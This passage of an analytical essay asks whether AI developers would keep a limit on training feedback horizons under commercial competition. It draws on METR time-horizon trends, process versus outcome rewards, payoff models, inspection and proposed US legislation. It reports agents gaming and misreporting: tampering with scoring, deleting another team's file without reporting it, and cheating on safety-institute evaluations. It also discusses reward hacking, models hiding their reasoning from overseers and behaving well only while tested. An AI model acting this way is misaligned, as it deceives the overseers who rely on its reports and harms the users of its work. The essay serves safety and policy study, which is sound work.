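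In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

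Eighteen months of work by one person comes to about 3,000 hours. If the latest pace continued, time horizons would reach that length in about two years. Measurement errors might not change that estimate much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error in the time horizons would move the date by about four months.

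The larger doubt is whether the trend means the same thing for tasks this long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) wrote that all its tasks at the time were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. It was also unclear whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone entirely, or only work for three years with the usual feedback from a manager.

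A 50% success rate is also too low for decomposition, which needs very reliable parts. If the chance of failure were constant over time, a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes and 99.9% of the time on tasks of just over two minutes. A 3,000-hour project contains more than 75,000 parts of that length. With a three-way vote on each part, the agents would get every part right about 79% of the time, assuming independent errors and a correct plan. METR can't easily test such high reliability. If 2% of its tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

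Even a perfect measure of task length would reveal little about value that appears after months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in an earlier version of the test as well specified, with clear criteria for success. A program that takes a person 27 hours to write may, like a mathematical proof, take only minutes to check. But the company running the product programme would have to wait until customers had used the product for some time before judging the work.

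Tasks with checkable answers are also the ones on which reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI has found that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR's November tests included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks. But METR's staff could judge a proposed evaluation soon after receiving it, so these tests measure judgement but not how well a model's decisions turn out a year later.

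*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and methods, and it doesn't show why real work is harder. Late results could be one reason, but so could unclear instructions, missing information and the need to work with other people. A developer could isolate the effect of late results by comparing real projects of similar length and difficulty whose results arrive after a day, a month and a year.

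## Whether a horizon limit can hold under competition

Developers of reasoning models have already faced, on a small scale, the choice of whether to keep feedback horizons short. In 2022 and 2023, scoring each step of a solution looked safer than scoring the final answer and at least as effective. By early 2025, one of the most successful methods rewarded almost nothing but the final answer.

### The move from process to outcome rewards

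Uesato and colleagues found the two kinds of feedback almost equal on school maths problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process feedback worked better on harder, competition-style problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues concluded that the safer method also improved capability, though they didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. In the same year, Anthropic wrote that rewarding good process might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond.

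In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. An early version learned almost entirely from whether its final answers were correct, and its score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual reasoning steps but gave up, because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether one was right. Human labels were too expensive to collect at scale, and when reward models were used instead, the models being trained learned to exploit them. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one costs almost nothing to run and is hard to exploit.

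The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues used their step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and DeepSeek agreed that step scores can help with choosing. The results also provide little evidence about long horizons. An attempt at a maths problem takes minutes, so DeepSeek showed that a horizon of minutes can beat a horizon of one step when a program can check the answer. The product programme has a horizon of eighteen months and no correct answer to check against.

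Safety researchers argued in 2025 about what to learn from this history. One recalled a consensus that developers should favour process rewards, and thought it had faded mainly because outcome rewards worked better, but also because the feared side effects had been mild so far. Models trained on outcomes still reasoned in readable language, and when they hacked their rewards, their reasoning usually showed it. The researcher concluded that developers will break a safety rule if doing so brings large gains in capability or poses no serious immediate danger, and expected them to do the same with the newer advice not to train models on how their reasoning looks.

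Shah disputed the history. He remembered perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who wanted process rewards for safety reasons. At OpenAI, he said, many people preferred outcome rewards, also for safety reasons. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its real reasons, whereas a reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. Another researcher, who remembered the history as Shah did, said that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome rewards but most had not, and expected process rewards to be uncompetitive.

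If Shah is right, competition overrode a preference that few people held, which is much weaker evidence that a horizon limit would fail than a broken commitment would be. The worry about hidden reasoning does apply to foresight approval, since an overseer who reads the agent's private reasoning and rewards what looks good also creates pressure to hide it. A developer could reduce this pressure by showing the overseer only the proposed action and the case for it.

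Shah also said he had never objected to outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers. He cares much more about long tasks whose results are open to interpretation. He thought it was still unclear whether developers would use outcome rewards for those, though he saw some signs that they would. Alibaba's training on whole software repositories, where the reward arrives hours later, is a step toward such tasks, although tests can still check most of what matters about a repository.

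### When dropping the limit pays

An example with invented numbers shows what the outcome depends on. Two developers share a market, and each earns 50 per quarter while both keep a horizon limit. If only one developer drops the limit, its stronger agent takes 10 from the rival, but the agent also misbehaves more, which costs the developer 4 in refunds, repairs and lost trust. That developer earns 50 + 10 − 4 = 56, and the rival earns 40. If both drop the limit, neither gains customers from the other and both pay the 4. The table shows what one developer earns in each case.

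| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | 50 | 40 |
| Developer drops the limit | 56 | 46 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Dropping the limit earns a developer 6 more whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 46 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept it.

Now suppose the stronger agent takes only 3 from the rival. A developer who drops the limit alone earns 50 + 3 − 4 = 49, which is less than 50. If the rival drops it first, the developer earns 47 by keeping the limit and 46 by following. Keeping it is better in both cases, and no agreement or law is needed. In general, if g is what a developer can take from its rival and c is its own cost from bad behaviour, dropping the limit pays exactly when

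g > c

Research that reduces the capability lost to a horizon limit lowers g, so it can stabilise restraint even if it makes no agent safer. One safety researcher similarly described the main purpose of technical work on safer training as reducing how much people must give up under a policy and how unstable the resulting situation is.

The timing of that research matters too. One of the researchers behind MONA expected developers to get poor results if they first try the method when serious problems appear, because they won't yet know how to produce good approval. Developers who have practised should do much better. The same researcher thought MONA might improve quality that customers can see. An ordinary coding agent might learn to leave out error checks to make its programs faster, and its developer might blame the later failures on bad luck. If code from a MONA agent caused fewer bugs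 over the following year, the developer would have a commercial reason to switch, and g would be negative.

The condition also has to hold for every serious competitor. A start-up with few assets and no reputation has less to lose from a badly behaved agent, so its c might be 1 when an established company's is 4. At g = 3, only the start-up drops the limit. That may be tolerable for one quarter, but the start-up can use its gains to grow.

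The table leaves out harm to outsiders, meaning people who are neither developers nor customers. Suppose each agent trained without the limit imposes an expected cost of 20 per quarter on them. Outsiders would be better off by 40 per quarter if both developers kept the limit, but neither developer's earnings reflect this. The example also assumes that the developers compete for a fixed amount of money. If long outcome training made agents so useful that each developer who used it earned another 6 from new customers, both would earn 52 without the limit, compared with 50 with it. The developers would then have no reason to want an agreement. Only outsiders would want the limit, and they would need a law to require it.

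Where the developers do face a dilemma, they might still cooperate because they meet again every quarter. Suppose each promises to keep the limit until it catches the other cheating, and then drops it for good. A cheat earns 6 extra per quarter until caught and 4 less per quarter afterwards. If developers value each quarter's earnings at a fraction δ of the previous quarter's, and detection takes n quarters, honesty pays when

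δ^n ≥ 0.6

With δ = 0.9, a detection delay of four quarters gives 0.66 and a delay of five gives 0.59. Restraint can therefore survive if developers expect rivals to discover cheating within a year, but not if they expect discovery to take fifteen months. The calculation assumes that the competition has no known end. Developers who expect one company to win the whole market soon have much less reason to worry about retaliation.

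### What there is to gain

The most ambitious estimate of the gain comes from the research organisation RAND, where Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can also replace them and multiply. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^α · [A · (L + ω·N)]^(1−α)

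where K is physical capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people each agent is worth. The exponent α, the share of output that goes to capital, is about a third. In Tool World, N is zero. If an economy suddenly had as many AI agents as human workers, and each was worth one person, output would rise by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. The agents also do research, which raises A, and more of them arrive as computing gets cheaper.

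Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, though Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs. In the report, Agent World's economy is between three and nearly four times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large, so a minority of runs with explosive growth presumably raises the average.

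These figures show why people want capable agents, but they are a poor estimate of g. Sytsma's two worlds differ in whether AI can replace people, not in how developers train it. An agent trained on next-step approval belongs in Agent World if it can do the job, just as it would count as an agent under Gwern's distinction between tools and agents. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, so the model can't show how much a horizon limit would improve safety. And we can't infer from faster growth across the whole economy how many customers would leave one developer for another.

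One of Sytsma's findings does bear on horizon limits. Economies in which AI agents made up 10–50% of researchers gained little over Tool World, while those above 90% were growing at least 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045. If short-horizon agents could do most research tasks, but people still had to choose the projects because a project's value shows only years later, human judgement might hold back the rest of the work. A modest loss of skill in the agents could then greatly reduce growth. The size of this effect depends on the model's assumptions about how agents and people combine in research, which nobody can yet test at that scale.

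Sytsma also estimated that staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified only if the benefits the model leaves out, such as safety and stability, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. In the model, reaching Agent World a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP. A government that believed these figures would need strong evidence of danger before it accepted a large loss of capability, though a small loss would be much easier to justify.

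### What badly behaved agents cost their developers

Companies now have some public data on how often agents misbehave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

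OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Suppose a company can give 1,000 jobs to either of two agents, one that cheats on 0.8% of jobs and one that cheats on 8.0%. The first would cheat 8 times and the second 80 times. If each case costs $500 to find and repair, the second agent's cheating would cost the company $36 more per job, so the company should still choose that agent if its work is worth more than $36 extra per job. The true difference in cost could be much smaller, since real tasks may tempt agents less often than tasks designed to tempt them. It could also be larger, since cheating that the company discovers late costs the most.

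Developers can't rely on testing to reveal the problem clearly either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models had to find hidden strings of text by an allowed route. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts, some of which the rules explicitly prohibited, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. A model that cheats on a test of skill may look more capable than it is, which makes it harder for a customer to compare g with c.

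Rates of bad behaviour differ enough between products for customers to care, and published rankings make it easier for them to act on this. But nobody has linked the differences to feedback horizons. Developers don't publish their horizons, and the models also differ in size, age and safety training. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on outcomes, as seems likely, its 0.8% rate means developers can reduce this kind of cheating without a horizon limit. That would weaken the commercial case for a limit, because dropping it would add less to c. Such tests would also be unlikely to catch the hacks that a horizon limit is meant to prevent, in which months pass between the preparation and the payoff.

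### Whether outsiders could detect a long horizon

Rivals and regulators can't determine the feedback horizon by examining a finished agent, since next-step approval can also produce a long-range planner, and an agent trained on annual profit may behave well throughout a week of testing. A horizon limit also has no visible physical sign, because changing the horizon can take a single line of code, whereas a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. One safety researcher thought a ban on very large models would be far easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning, and preferred smaller models trained on process. Even so, the researcher thought countries would have to cooperate somewhat better than they have on nuclear weapons.

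An inspector with access to the training code could test the horizon directly by taking a recorded attempt, changing only the reward at step 20, and recomputing how training adjusts the action at step 1. If the adjustment changes, the horizon is at least 19 steps. The test would catch a method such as GRPO.

The inspection would miss the indirect routes by which late results can influence training. A developer could keep the most profitable of ten agents after a year, or retrain the overseer on the agent's results. The inspector would therefore also need to see the overseer's training data and the reasons for choosing each model. Some of these routes leave other evidence. To learn from eighteen-month results, a developer has to collect them from customers, and its contracts, databases and employees could all reveal that collection.

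Simulation makes a horizon limit harder to define. A simulated product programme might cover eighteen months but take an hour to run, so a rule that capped the horizon at a week of real time would permit training on the whole programme. The rule would have to limit simulated time or the number of actions instead. A developer could get around a limit on actions by letting the agent do more in each one.

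A reader of the MONA work suggested that developers could publish enough about their training for outsiders to notice when long-horizon optimisation caused a failure. One of MONA's researchers replied that this would require drastically more transparency, which would conflict with security and the developers' business interests unless extensive access were limited to a very small group.

### What the law could reach

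In the best-known proposal for a legal limit, "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. This would not require inspecting the horizon of every model. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long period. The definition includes agents trained by reinforcement learning on distant rewards.

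Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't establish whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe. An agent that recognises a test has an incentive to behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may give it a real opportunity to do harm. They therefore want regulators to act before such an agent exists, by estimating what resources it would take to build one and strictly controlling those resources. These controls would be easier to enforce than a limit on feedback horizons because computing power is easier to measure.

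It is less clear how the proposal would treat next-step approval, where the long-term judgement comes from the overseer. A regulator could say that the agent has no long-term goal, or that the agent and overseer together are a long-term planner. The second reading would remove much of the advantage of using MONA. "Sufficiently capable" and "long" also need numerical thresholds, and a developer with an eighteen-month product to launch would argue for lenient ones.

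American legislators have started writing bills on advanced AI, but the bills target things other than feedback horizons. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original version relied on independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

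None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would cap a feedback horizon. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the government's AI testing centre require developers to limit how fast their most advanced models improve or what inputs go into building them, and to maintain a set amount of meaningful human oversight. "Inputs" most naturally means chips or data. A regulator might argue that records of late results are data, or that meaningful oversight includes a person's judgement of each important step in training. A developer could reasonably contest either reading in court, so a legislature that wanted a horizon limit would do better to state it explicitly.

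Two other parts of the SAFE AI Act could affect horizons, though neither mentions them. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the kind of extensive access for a few people that MONA's researcher had in mind. An evaluator who can look at training code could run the reward test, provided the job covers how developers train models as well as how the finished models behave. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the two-developer example, suppose courts made each developer pay 7 of the 20 its agent costs outsiders. Then c would rise from 4 to 11, which is more than the 10 a developer could gain, and both would keep the limit without any inspection. This works only if victims can prove who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay, and neither is likely in the worst disasters.

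Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Liability would make developers pay for this kind of harm to outsiders. The outline also includes civil penalties and leaves states free to pass stricter laws.

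If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take eighteen months to start, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. Developers could change their training methods several times during those eighteen months. Developers abroad could also continue to train as they like unless other countries adopted similar rules.

### A six-week delay and a lasting handicap

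Two events in late 2026 contradict the strongest version of the competitive argument, which is that no leading developer will accept any delay for safety.

In September, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies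 are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI rejected one model because of how it behaved, and Anthropic delayed a stage of training that comes before most reinforcement learning. Both gave up time while rivals kept working, so companies can show some restraint under commercial pressure, but neither decision involved a horizon limit.

The effect on the wider race was probably small too, since a six-week delay to one stage of work at one company holds up only part of that company's work and almost none of anyone else's. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an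 international agreement. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's conduct in Washington suggests another limit to its restraint. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that the company had circulated to legislators, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists embedded evaluators and a legal speed limit among the principles that Amodei proposed six weeks later. A company may be willing to accept a burdensome rule if it binds competitors too, as the two-developer example would predict.

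A pause is easier to accept than a horizon limit because the company knows roughly how much it will lose and can announce the end in advance. A pause can also lead to a better-behaved model, which is a better product. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test when OpenAI released it in November, though nobody outside the company can say how much the extra time contributed. A horizon limit has no end date. In the two-developer example, a company that keeps the limit after its rival has dropped it gives up 6 per quarter, which comes to about 3 over six weeks and 72 over three years.

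The loss may also grow. At the pace METR measured in November, task lengths double every 3.6 months, so a six-week delay leaves a developer's agent handling tasks about 23% shorter than a rival's. That gap stays the same if both then improve at the same speed. But if a horizon limit slows progress by 10%, doubling takes 4 months and the gap keeps widening. The developer's agent would handle tasks about 21% shorter than the rival's after one year, close to the effect of the six-week delay, and 50% shorter after three years.

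How long a leader could stay ahead under a horizon limit depends on how much the limit slows it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6–12 months in most cases. A limit that slowed every American company by 10% would use up a six-month lead in five years, and one that slowed them by a third would do so in eighteen months. These figures treat task length as a measure of overall capability, which it isn't, and assume that the Chinese developers' pace stays the same.

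The loss might instead stay constant. Barak and Edelman's critic expected that a developer could quickly fine-tune a strong short-horizon model to pursue distant goals. If so, a developer with a horizon limit could catch up soon after dropping it, so keeping it for now would be less risky. The limit would then be easier to adopt but also easier to abandon, since one bad quarter might be enough to make the company drop it, and its rivals might not find out for a year.
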